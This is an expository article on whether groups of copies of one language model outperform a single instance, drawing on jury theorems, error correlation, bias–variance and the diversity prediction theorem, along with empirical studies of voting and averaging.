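# When many copies of one AI model do better or worse than a single instance

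## What counts as many copies, and what they are compared with

A large language model produces text piece by piece, using billions of numbers called weights to determine how probable each next piece is. The weights are fixed during training, before anyone uses the model, and a company can load them onto many processors to run the model thousands of times at once. Each run is a copy, or instance, with its own input and random draws but the same weights as the others. Copies can vote on an answer, average their estimates, make separate attempts that a test then checks, discuss a problem over several rounds, divide it into parts, or review one another's work. Whether any of this beats a single run depends on the task and on how similar the copies' errors are. It also depends on what "a single run" means, which varies between published comparisons.

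Very large groups of copies already work on hard problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question open for roughly 90 years. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 agents running on one unreleased model found the proof. (An agent is an instance that can act in steps, for example by calling a tool or sending a message.) The developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI as saying the run took 88 hours and produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). We can't tell from the proof alone how much the number of agents contributed, because that would take a second run with fewer agents and the same 130 billion tokens.

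Xu and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), observe that most multi-agent systems run on a single underlying model, partly because choosing a model for each role multiplies the options a designer must test. In a job advertisement, Anthropic describes training its model Claude to work in large groups as a new way to put more computing power into an answer. Forecasts of AI progress also rely on such groups, but Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), argues that extra agents mostly add speed. He says predictions of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, assume far larger gains on hard problems than experiments have found. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when several agents on one model agree, they may all be wrong in the same way, and an operator who sees only the agreement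 cannot tell whether they are.

### What copies share and how they differ

Copies share the knowledge, gaps in knowledge and working habits that training put into the weights. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives an example in which five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were asked how many metres long the line would be if everyone in Australia joined hands in a straight line. The copies had the same prompt and could not see one another's replies. The reference answer is 45.7 million metres. Four copies answered 2.5, 2.5, 3 and 4 million, and the fifth answered 25 million.

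All five copies sensibly multiplied the population by one person's arm span, but four then reported a figure about a tenth of the product in their own working. The geometric mean of the five answers (the usual average for quantities that range over many powers of ten) is about 4.5 million, a tenth of the reference. Fortuna and Bertalanič drew this question at random from 115 on which the five estimates were close together and their average was far off, so it illustrates a shared error but doesn't show how common such errors are. An error can also be shared by only some of the copies, as it was here, where one of the five avoided it.

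That copy differed from the other four only by chance. When a model generates text, a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most probable next piece of text. At zero it never does, so copies with the same prompt should in principle produce the same text. Fortuna and Bertalanič took thirty answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B at several temperatures. On GSM-Hard, a set of school arithmetic problems with large numbers, the thirty answers contained an average of 3.3 different values at temperature 0.2 and 13 at temperature 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the average rose only from 1.1 to 1.6. The accuracy of a single answer barely changed on either set. Random sampling therefore produces varied answers when the model is unsure and the answer can be any number, but almost no variety when the model strongly favors one of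 a few options. At a low temperature and with few options, a group of copies may produce little besides the modal answer, which is the answer the model gives most often to a question.

Designers can also make copies differ on purpose. Xu and colleagues represent an agent as a base model, a prompt that sets its role, and a set of tools, with links between agents that determine what each one reads. One copy may be told to write a program and another to criticise it. One may have a search engine, or may have read a file that the others have not, which gives it a different context (the text the model draws on when it generates more text).

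Giving a copy a different context or a search tool can bring in evidence that the other copies lack, while changing its random draw, wording or role affects only what it does with evidence they all have. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) states as a theorem that if no copy has relevant evidence beyond what they all share, and no outside source gives feedback, exchanging messages cannot add information about the correct answer. The exchange may still help, because a model with limited computation rarely extracts everything from a text at the first reading. The benefit then comes from the extra computation, which can also be added in other ways.

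One of those ways is to let a single instance play every part. Xu and colleagues describe a procedure that keeps one running conversation and appends each role's instructions when that role's turn comes. They prove that it yields the same distribution of transcripts as separate copies would, provided that the tools behave predictably, the order of turns depends only on the visible conversation, and the random draws match or the model uses none. This is because both arrangements give the same text to the same weights at every step. The single conversation often needs less computation, since it can store its computations on text it has already processed, whereas separate copies may each have to process that text again. But it cannot provide answers generated without sight of one another, separate contexts, or parallel work. A "team" that uses none of these is a way of organising one instance's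 work.

Researchers define a homogeneous group differently. Xu and colleagues call a system homogeneous if all its agents have the same base model, whatever their prompts. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, count different prompts and tools as diversity too. Their main finding, that two diverse agents can match or exceed sixteen identical ones, therefore does not by itself imply that the two must be different models. A group of copies, in the sense that matters for shared errors, is any group whose members all have the same weights. A mixed group is one whose members are different models.

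### Three meanings of "better than a single instance"

A group may beat one quick pass of the model, one instance with the same computing budget as the whole group, or, if the group is mixed, its own best member. Success in one comparison does not imply success in the others.

A quick pass is the easiest opponent, because the budgets are so unequal. If K copies discuss a question for T rounds, they make K × T calls to the model where the quick pass makes one, and in every round after the opening one each copy must also read what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many independent answers the same tokens would buy:

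KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call, with the prompt making up the rest, and each copy reads only the latest message from each of its peers. When prompts are as long as answers, r is one half. Five copies running for two rounds then make ten calls, and reading their peers' messages adds as many tokens as another ten calls. The discussion therefore uses as many tokens as twenty separate answers.

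Suppose now that such a discussion produces these scores, which are invented:

| Method | Tokens per question | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One quick pass | 1,000 | 60 |
| Five copies, two rounds of discussion | 20,000 | 68 |
| One instance with a longer time to think | 20,000 | 72 |

The group scores 8 points higher than the quick pass but 4 points lower than the single instance with an equal budget. The larger budget added 12 points, and using it for discussion instead of longer thought took away 4. A paper that reported only the top two rows would credit the discussion with a gain that came from the extra tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies found the same reversal in published results on debate.

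Many researchers use a vote over several independent answers from one model as their "single-agent" baseline. *PACE* also classes such a vote as single-agent, because no call reads another call's output. But the voters are still multiple copies of the model. When a debate loses to such a vote, the result is evidence against discussion between copies, but it doesn't show whether several copies do better than one long train of thought.

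"The same budget" can also mean several things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, waiting time, number of independent answers, and calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalise all six at once. Ten copies in parallel may cost ten times as much as one and finish just as soon, which may suit a user in a hurry. *PACE* requires experimenters to declare in advance which resources count. Under its rule, the group has shown no benefit from communication if a baseline with no more of those resources does as well, and a win for the group counts only against a baseline that used at least as much of them.

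Comparing a group with its best member makes little sense for identical copies, because they all have the same expected score and only luck puts one ahead. In a mixed group, this comparison can make the group look worse than a single model even when it beats the average member. Fortuna and Bertalanič selected a strong combination of five different models and had them vote on questions from five benchmarks. The vote was right 83.2% of the time, about 22 percentage points above the average member. The strongest member scored 86.8%, so anyone who already knew which model that was would have done better using it alone.

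### Steiner's task types

Social psychologists faced the problem of choosing a baseline long before language models existed. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, illustrate it with a fictitious experiment in which one person pulls 100 kg and a group of four pulls 105 kg. The group outperforms the individual but falls far short of the 400 kg or so that four people should manage. A group's potential is what it could achieve if its members' separate efforts combined perfectly. This depends on the kind of task, since no one would expect four climbers to scale a mountain four times as fast as one. The psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed the standard classification of tasks in 1972, and Fortuna and Bertalanič have applied it to groups of AI agents.

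In a disjunctive task, only one member of the group needs to be correct. For example, if the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, forty-nine of fifty attempts can fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one half, this is 75% for two attempts and 87.5% for three, and by the twentieth there is almost nothing left to gain. The group must also recognise the correct attempt. Psychologists call it a eureka effect when a solution is obvious once someone has found it. AI systems can use a verifier to identify a correct attempt, meaning a test, a proof checker or another model that judges whether an attempt is correct.

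In a compensatory task, such as a forecast or a rough numerical estimate like the length of the Australian line, the result is the average of the members' answers. Errors can cancel only if some members guess too high and others too low. The five copies of Qwen2.5-7B all guessed too low, so adding more copies with the same bias would not have brought their average closer to the truth.

In an additive task, such as brainstorming or searching a piece of software for as many flaws as possible, the group's result is all the ideas or flaws its members find, with duplicates counted once. Identical copies are at a disadvantage because their shared habits lead them to the same ideas.

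In a conjunctive task, every part must be right. For example, a change to a large program may need one copy to find the fault, another to write the repair and a third to update everything that depends on it, and a mistake by any of them makes the whole change fail. If ten parts each succeed 95% of the time, independently, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck note that human groups get worse at such tasks as they grow, because a larger group is more likely to contain a very weak member. Copies with the same prompt and tools don't differ in ability in this way, but each additional part is another chance for a random error.

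Fortuna and Bertalanič insist that these labels describe how a system combines its members' outputs as much as they describe the task. On their estimation questions, averaged over ten models, a single copy came within a factor of ten of the reference 31.6% of the time, and the geometric mean of thirty copies did so 33.4% of the time. At least one of the thirty copies was that close on 57.3% of questions. Using thirty copies therefore helps very little if the task is treated as compensatory and the estimates are averaged. It could help much more if the task is treated as disjunctive, but that requires a verifier that can pick out the good estimate, and nobody had one.

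Voting fits the scheme awkwardly. Fortuna and Bertalanič classify it as a disjunctive task because the group has to settle on one answer, but a lone correct voter loses to four who make the same mistake. A vote selects the most common answer, and whether that answer is right depends on how often each voter errs and how correlated their errors are. These two quantities are central to the jury theorem, the classical result on majority decisions.

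## What voting and averaging gain when errors are shared

In 1785, the French mathematician and political thinker Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about groups that choose between two options by majority vote, where exactly one option is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly and that the voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter was wrong gives no information about the others. If p is above one half, larger groups are right more often, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

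For an odd number of voters N, Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, write that probability as

P(N) = Σ C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h), summed over h from (N + 1)/2 to N

Here h is the number of correct votes, and C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of N. Each term is the probability of one winning count. With eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), a correct majority has between six and eleven votes, and the six terms are 0.2207, 0.2365, 0.1774, 0.0887, 0.0266 and 0.0036. They add up to 0.7535, so the group is right about 75% of the time. With 101 voters, the figure is 97.9%. If p is 0.4 instead, the group is right 24.7% of the time with eleven voters and 2.1% with 101.

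Grofman and colleagues also give a formula for the effect of two extra voters. Their votes can change the outcome only if a single vote separated the two sides. If both newcomers are right, they rescue a group that was one vote short, and if both are wrong, they ruin a group that was one vote ahead. After simplification, the net change is

P(N + 2) − P(N) = C(N, m) × [p(1 − p)]^m × (2p − 1), where m = (N + 1)/2

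Only the factor 2p − 1 can be negative, so extra voters help when p is above one half and hurt when it is below. Their effect shrinks as the group grows, and shrinks fastest when p is far from one half, because the outcome is then already nearly certain.

### Common causes

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, argue that the theorem's conclusion is too extreme because it assumes that voters are independent. If 100,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, the theorem implies that their majority is wrong about once in eight billion decisions, which is more reliable than any real electorate.

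One way to relax the independence assumption is to let voters influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a model by Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability a and otherwise decides alone. Anyone deciding alone, including the leader, is right with probability p. When the leader is wrong, each other voter must ignore the leader and judge correctly to be right, which happens with probability (1 − a)p. A large group can outvote a mistaken leader if this probability is above one half. For p = 0.6, a must be below one sixth. If voters copy the leader more often than that, a very large group is right exactly when the leader is, which is 60% of the time. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to voters of unequal ability and derives a bound on how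 many of them a group needs.

Krishna Ladha (1992) described dependence by the correlation between pairs of voters, and showed that shared information can correlate the votes of people who never communicate. The same applies to copies of a model that answer without seeing each other's answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks its economic advisers at the end of 2007 whether a recession is coming. Even if the advisers never talk to each other, they all read the same statistics and rely on the same theories, so if the banks' accounts look healthier than the banks really are, most of the advisers will be wrong together.

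The statistics and the theories are common causes, meaning factors that affect more than one vote. Once all the common causes are fixed, the advisers' remaining errors are independent. Condorcet's reasoning then applies to one decision problem at a time, using the value of p for that problem. This value may be below one half, however good the advisers are on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between the theorem's two assumptions. Fixing more circumstances makes it more plausible that the voters' errors are independent, but less plausible that the voters are more often right than wrong in every one of those circumstances.

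Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which this makes large groups worse than individuals. Each voter is right with probability 0.99 on the easy half of the problems and 0.49 on the difficult half, so a single voter is right 74% of the time. A very large group gets every easy problem right and every difficult one wrong, so it scores 50%. Accuracy falls slowly as the group grows because 0.49 is close to one half. The binomial formula gives about 71% for 101 voters and 51% for 10,001. An experiment with a few dozen voters would barely detect the decline.

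Under their new jury theorem, a group's accuracy approaches a limit as the group grows, and that limit is not always 100%. It equals the share of problems on which a voter is right more than half the time, plus half the share on which a voter is right exactly half the time. They also prove that larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones if, across problems, p exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by the same amount. For example, problems with p = 0.7 must be at least as common as problems with p = 0.3. The earlier example breaks this condition because p is often 0.49 and never 0.51.

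### The effective number of votes

Correlation also limits how much information a vote count carries. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of one score, which measures how widely it scatters around its average, is p(1 − p). If two votes have correlation ρ, their covariance is ρp(1 − p). The share of correct votes is the sum of N scores divided by N. Its variance is therefore the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

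Variance of the vote share = p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For independent votes, ρ is zero and the variance is p(1 − p)/N. The average of N correlated votes therefore has the same variance as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, which is the effective number of votes. Survey statisticians make the same adjustment when they interview people who resemble one another, such as members of one household. Fortuna and Bertalanič trace this adjustment to Leslie Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965).

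If ρ is 0.2, ten votes are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8. For large N the formula approaches N/(Nρ), so the ceiling is 1/ρ. That is five independent votes when ρ is 0.2 and two when ρ is 0.5, however many votes are cast.

### Independent on each question, correlated across questions

Copies of a model with the same prompt each make their own random draws, so their answers to any one question are independent. Someone who already knew that the model gets a question right 20% of the time would learn nothing about the second copy's answer from seeing the first. Across a set of questions, however, the copies' errors are correlated, because some questions are hard for every copy. An observer who doesn't know how hard a question is, and sees one copy fail, should expect the others to do badly too.

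To calculate the correlation, let p_k be the probability that a copy answers question k correctly, and p̄ the average of p_k over all questions. Two copies are both right on question k with probability p_k². Over the whole set, they are both right as often as the average of p_k². If there were no correlation, they would both be right with probability p̄². The difference between the average of a square and the square of an average is the variance, so the covariance of two copies is Var(p_k), and

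ρ = Var(p_k) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

The error correlation ρ between copies of one model thus measures how much the questions vary in difficulty for that model. It would be 0 if every question were equally difficult, and 1 if the model always succeeded on some questions and always failed on the rest. In the second case, a thousand copies would do no better than one.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each. A copy has a 0.9 chance of being right on 60 of them and a 0.2 chance on the other 40, so its average accuracy is 62%. Two copies then answer a question picked at random. If one copy is right, the other is right with probability 81%, because the question is probably one of the 60. That probability falls to 31% if the first copy is wrong. The difference between the two probabilities is ρ, which is 0.50 here. By the formula above, no group of copies is worth more than two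 independent votes on this test.

### Voting converges to the modal answer

When three copies vote, the majority is right on an easy question, which each copy answers correctly with probability 0.9, with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. On a hard question, where each copy's probability is 0.2, the majority's is 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.104. With 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, the expected score is 60 × 0.972 + 40 × 0.104, or 62.5 out of 100. With five copies, the majority's probabilities are 0.991 on easy questions and 0.058 on hard ones, and the expected score is 61.8. As more copies vote, the expected score approaches 60, below the 62 expected from a single copy, because the majority gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong.

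The formula for two extra voters explains why the score rises and then falls. Going from one copy to three gains 4.3 points on the easy questions and loses 3.8 on the hard ones. Going from three to five gains only 1.2 points on the easy questions, because the group already gets nearly all of them right, and loses 1.8 on the hard ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič credit this explanation of the rise and fall to *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024), by Lingjiao Chen and colleagues.

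A different mix of questions has the opposite result. Suppose that a copy has a 0.6 chance on 80 questions and a 0.1 chance on the other 20. One copy scores 50%, worse than on the previous test, but voting helps a great deal:

| Copies voting | 60 questions at 0.9 and 40 at 0.2 | 80 questions at 0.6 and 20 at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 52.4% |
| 5 | 61.8% | 54.8% |
| 11 | 60.4% | 60.3% |
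| 101 | 60.0% | 78.3% |
| Very many | 60% | 80% |

Voting makes the model's most frequent answer to each question nearly certain to win, whether or not it is correct. The gain therefore comes from questions where the model is right somewhat more than half the time, since its answers vary but the correct one is the most common. A model that is nearly always right on some questions and usually wrong on the rest gains almost nothing. Both tests violate Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition on how p varies, yet the score on one of them rises steadily. The condition is sufficient to guarantee improvement but not necessary for it.

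The table also shows that the effective number of votes is easy to misuse. On the test with 0.6 and 0.1, ρ is 0.16, so the ceiling is about six votes. Condorcet's formula, given six independent votes and an average accuracy of 50%, would predict no gain, but the real gain is 30 points. The prediction fails because the effective number describes how much the vote share varies across a whole set of questions, which does not determine how often that share exceeds one half.

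Correlation does limit the gain in another way. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that, when there are two possible answers, the accuracy of a very large vote can differ from that of a single copy by at most

2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ)

On each question, unlimited voting moves accuracy from p_k to either 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The change is the smaller of p_k and 1 − p_k, which is never more than 2p_k(1 − p_k). Averaging this limit over all questions gives the bound. If copies are right 60% of the time and ρ is 0.9, voting can raise or lower accuracy by at most 4.8 percentage points, however many copies vote.

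Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated how often each of 13 small open models gives each answer to each question, then used these frequencies to predict the accuracy of votes by groups of up to 30 copies. Across 650 combinations of model, test and group size, the predictions differed from the observed accuracy by an average of 0.48 percentage points. This is good evidence that copies that cannot see one another behave like independent draws on each question.

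Mixed ability among voters affects a majority vote very differently from mixed difficulty among questions. Grofman and colleagues report a theorem that a majority of independent voters of unequal ability still approaches certainty as the group grows, if their average p is above one half. Suppose 60 people are each right with probability 0.9 on every question, 40 others are right with probability 0.2, and all their errors are independent. The average is again 62%, but now the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, because the strong voters usually outvote the weak ones on every question. Copies of one model are closer to the earlier case, where the majority was right only 60% of the time, because they all find the same questions hard.

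An observer who overlooks this will trust agreement between copies too much. Grofman and colleagues show that, for independent voters, the odds that the majority is right are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the winning margin. If p is 0.62 and five independent voters all agree, they have a 92% chance of being right. On the test with 0.9 and 0.2, five copies are unanimously right on about 35 questions and unanimously wrong on about 13, so when all five agree, they are right only 73% of the time.

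Voting could approach the truth on every question if each voter had separate evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. If each test is more likely to be right than wrong, and no common influence affects them, a large enough group of doctors will almost surely reach the correct diagnosis. Copies that each run a new experiment or search a different source come closer to this case than copies that answer from what they learned in training. But the encyclopedia considers it implausible that voters would have no common influences at all, and copies share the same weights, which affect how each copy interprets its results.

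### More than two possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, the most common answer can win without a majority. Under this plurality rule, the correct answer only needs to be more probable than each individual wrong answer. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem to such votes. Suppose each copy gives the correct answer 40% of the time and three wrong answers 25%, 20% and 15% of the time. A large enough vote will almost surely pick the correct answer, even though each copy is usually wrong. If each copy is still right 40% of the time but gives the wrong answers 45%, 10% and 5% of the time, a large vote will almost surely pick the wrong answer given 45% of the time.

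How many copies a vote needs depends on the gap d between the correct answer's probability and that of its strongest rival. In proving their result on modal answers, Fortuna and Bertalanič show that with N copies, the rival ties or wins with probability at most exp(−Nd²/2). If the correct answer has probability 40% and the rival 25%, the gap is 0.15, and 267 copies are enough to guarantee a risk of 5% or less. This bound is conservative, and a normal approximation suggests that about 75 copies are enough. By either calculation, halving the gap quadruples the number of copies needed.

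Suppose the earlier test, where the model has a 0.9 chance of being right on 60 questions and a 0.2 chance on the other 40, asks for numbers instead of a choice between two options. Suppose also that on each of the 40 hard questions, the model's errors fall evenly on eight wrong numbers, each with probability 0.1. The correct number, at 0.2, is then the most common answer, so a vote among very many copies would get all 100 questions right, compared with only 60 when there were two options. The correlation is still 0.50, because ρ depends only on whether each copy is right or wrong, not on which wrong answer it gives. Predicting how well a vote will do on open-ended questions therefore requires knowing how concentrated the errors are.

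Copies of a model often give the same wrong answer, because a misleading phrase in the question or a false belief from training can affect many of them at once. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, studied questions on which the majority of agents was wrong but at least one agent had the correct answer. A majority vote scores zero on these questions by definition. They had a model compare the agents' reasoning at the points where it diverged, and this recovered the correct answer on about 65% of such questions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The agents' reasoning contained information that the vote count discarded and that more votes of the same kind would not have recovered.

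### Averaging estimates

Numerical estimates behave in a similar way, with bias in the place of a wrong modal answer. On a given question, let b be the average error of a model's estimates. Every copy shares this bias. Each copy's error is b plus a random deviation, which averages zero and has variance σ². When N copies average their estimates, the result has error b plus the average of N independent deviations, and the variance of that average is σ²/N. Squaring the error produces a cross term, 2b times the average deviation, whose expected value is zero. What remains is

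Expected squared error = b² + σ²/N

Suppose the true value is 100 and a model's estimates average 80 with a standard deviation of 30. One copy has an expected squared error of 400 + 900 = 1,300, a typical error of about 36. Averaging nine copies reduces the squared error to 400 + 100 = 500, a typical error of about 22. Averaging 900 copies reduces it to 401, a typical error of about 20. Averaging can remove only the 900 that comes from variation between copies, and the first eight extra copies remove 800 of that.

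A model can look unbiased over a whole test and still be far off on each question. If it guesses ten times too high on half the questions and ten times too low on the other half, its average error, in powers of ten, is zero. This cancellation across questions doesn't help a group of copies, because they average their answers to one question at a time, and on each question they all err in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič found two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, whose errors on rough numerical estimates averaged close to zero over 529 questions, although their estimates on individual questions were biased.

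Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the split into bias and variance on ten models, using the logarithms of the estimates. The split predicted the error of the averaged estimate to within 0.6%, on average, for every group size up to 30. Bias accounted for about 87% of a single copy's squared error, so averaging more copies could remove at most the other 13%. Some of that bias came from absurd reference answers in the benchmark, but bias still accounted for 82% of the error after they removed the suspect questions.

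### The diversity prediction theorem

The social scientist Scott Page is known for a related identity, the diversity prediction theorem, which is separate from the claim by Page and Lu Hong that diversity can "trump" ability. For any set of estimates and any true value,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Suppose the true value is 12 and three people guess 6, 9 and 15. Their average is 10, so the group's squared error is 4. The individual squared errors are 36, 9 and 9, which average 18. The squared distances from 10 are 16, 1 and 25, so the diversity is 14. Subtracting the diversity from the average individual error gives 18 − 14 = 4, which is the group's squared error.

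The identity holds because each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the group's average, plus the error of that average. Squaring this sum and averaging over the group eliminates the cross term, because differences from an average always add up to zero. This requires no assumption about independence or ability. The squared error of the group's average estimate is therefore never larger than the average squared error of its members.

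The identity also applies to the five copies of Qwen2.5-7B that estimated the length of a line of Australians. Measured in powers of ten, their average squared error was 1.15 and their diversity was 0.14, so the squared error of their combined estimate was 1.01. Averaging therefore removed about an eighth of the squared error. Nearly all of the diversity came from the one copy that answered 25 million.

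The identity does not guarantee that more diversity will reduce a group's error. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, argues that individual error and diversity depend on the same estimates, so one cannot freely raise diversity while holding individual error fixed. He gives a case with two estimates in which diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the group's squared error becomes more than forty times larger. Under the identity, a group can be both diverse and badly wrong if its members are wrong enough individually, contrary to a lecture Romaniega quotes in which Page told students that a large collective error requires diversity to be small. Romaniega acknowledges that Page is more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he warns against choosing a group for diversity alone.

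Changing the three guesses from the example, with the true value still 12, supports the objection:

| Guesses | Average | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 9, 15 | 10 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| 6, 9, 21 | 12 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 2, 8, 20 | 10 | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| 6, 9, 30 | 15 | 123 | 114 | 9 |

Every change to the original guesses at least triples diversity, but the group's error falls to zero in one case, stays the same in another and more than doubles in the last. The change in error depends on whether the new guesses move the average toward the true value, which the amount of diversity does not determine.

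Romaniega calls the average individual error the group's "maximum" error, which is reasonable because the group can never do worse than that, but his claim that this maximum rises whenever diversity does is too strong. Suppose the true value is 12, and three people who all guessed 5 change their guesses to 6, 9 and 15. Diversity rises from 0 to 14, while the average individual error falls from 49 to 18. A weaker claim is true: diversity can never exceed the average individual error, so a large enough increase in diversity must raise that error.

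For copies of one model, splitting the error into bias and variance shows which of these cases to expect. The expected individual squared error is b² + σ², and the expected diversity is σ²(1 − 1/N). If a designer makes the random draws more variable without changing the model's average estimate, σ² grows. Diversity rises, but individual error rises slightly more, so the group's error, b² + σ²/N, gets slightly worse. Extra randomness helps only if it also reduces the bias. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 with four models on the estimation questions. The higher settings increased the spread of the copies' estimates by 30–70%, but the groups' accuracy hardly changed.

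## How much error copies of one model share in practice

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured shared error directly. They ran 13 open models in groups of up to 30 and collected about 68 million answers. Five of their question sets have answers that are simply right or wrong: GSM8K and GSM-Hard (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), MMLU-Hard (exam questions from many subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The sixth is the set of 529 rough numerical estimates from the previous section, known as Fermi problems. Averaged over the 13 models, the results on the first five were:

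| Question set | One copy right | Vote of 30 right | At least one of 30 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.3% | 34.3% | 54.4% |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0% | 19.1% | 28.9% |
| MATH-500 | 29.7% | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| MMLU-Hard | 52.4% | 52.9% | 67.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.1% | 83.7% | 88.4% |

The last column is coverage, the share of questions on which at least one attempt is correct. Thirty copies raised coverage by 5 to 20 percentage points, but voting raised accuracy by 2.4 points at most. (Some of the coverage on the two multiple-choice sets, MMLU-Hard and ARC-Challenge, is luck, because thirty guesses among a few options will often include the right one.)

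The error correlation ρ ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 across models and question sets, with an average of 0.78. By the formula for the effective number of votes, thirty copies are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes at the lowest correlation and 1.03 at the highest.

On the Fermi problems, a single copy was off by 1.84 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 70. Errors above three powers of ten were counted as three so that a few absurd reference answers would not dominate the average. Averaging five copies reduced the error to 1.73, about 6% less, and averaging thirty reduced it to 1.71, or a factor of about 50. Adding more copies would have helped little, because most of the error was the shared bias described in the previous section.

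Averaging helped the least accurate models most. Averaging five copies reduced the error by 8–15% for the three models with the largest errors and by less than 3% for the three with the smallest. For the most accurate model, Qwen3-14B, the error fell by 0.9%, which could be chance. This suggests that averaging removes less of the error in better models, but the comparison included only ten small models.

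### Answering before or after reasoning

All 13 models are small, with 3 to 20 billion weights, and Fortuna and Bertalanič sampled at a fairly low temperature of 0.4. The prompt probably matters more than model size or temperature, because it called for the final answer first and a short rationale afterwards, so most models had to answer before working through the problem.

Two of the models, gpt-oss-20b and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, reason before answering regardless of the prompt. Their average correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the others. A vote among thirty copies scored 7.2 points higher than a single copy for one of these models and 2.8 points higher for the other, while voting changed every other model's score by at most one point. Part of the benefit may come from the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ran out of tokens on 44% of the MATH-500 problems, and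 in a group, some copies may finish a problem that others don't.

Voting became popular for models that write out their reasoning. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and picks the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, scored 56.5% on GSM8K with one chain and 74.4% with a vote over forty. Working in steps gives a model many chances to make random slips. When the answer can be any number, those slips tend to produce different wrong answers, while the correct chains all agree.

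Junyou Li and colleagues reported further gains from sampling and voting in *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024). In the same year, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues reported the rise and fall in voting accuracy explained in the previous section. Their finding contradicts *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which states that self-consistency improves steadily with more samples.

### Voting with reasoning models

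Developers now train many models to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It is hard to isolate the effect of reasoning by comparing such a model with an ordinary one, because the two usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. He took eight answers to each problem from two sizes of the model, on five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions.

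Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. For example, if four of the eight answers are wrong and they are 7, 7, 7 and 9, three of the six pairs match, and the score is 0.5. Switching reasoning on raised the score in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The score also rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems on which both modes made at least two errors. This suggests that the score doesn't rise only because a reasoning model's remaining errors are on harder problems.

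Reasoning makes errors more alike, which hurts a vote, but also rarer. It cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, a vote among eight copies removed about a quarter of a single copy's errors, both for reasoning models and for the others. Since the reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time, this raised their score by only 1.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the others. On the other four question sets, voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'. So voting still helps open reasoning models with up to 32 billion weights, although it adds few points on tests where they already make few errors.

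Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident copies' votes, using eight models and five question sets, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

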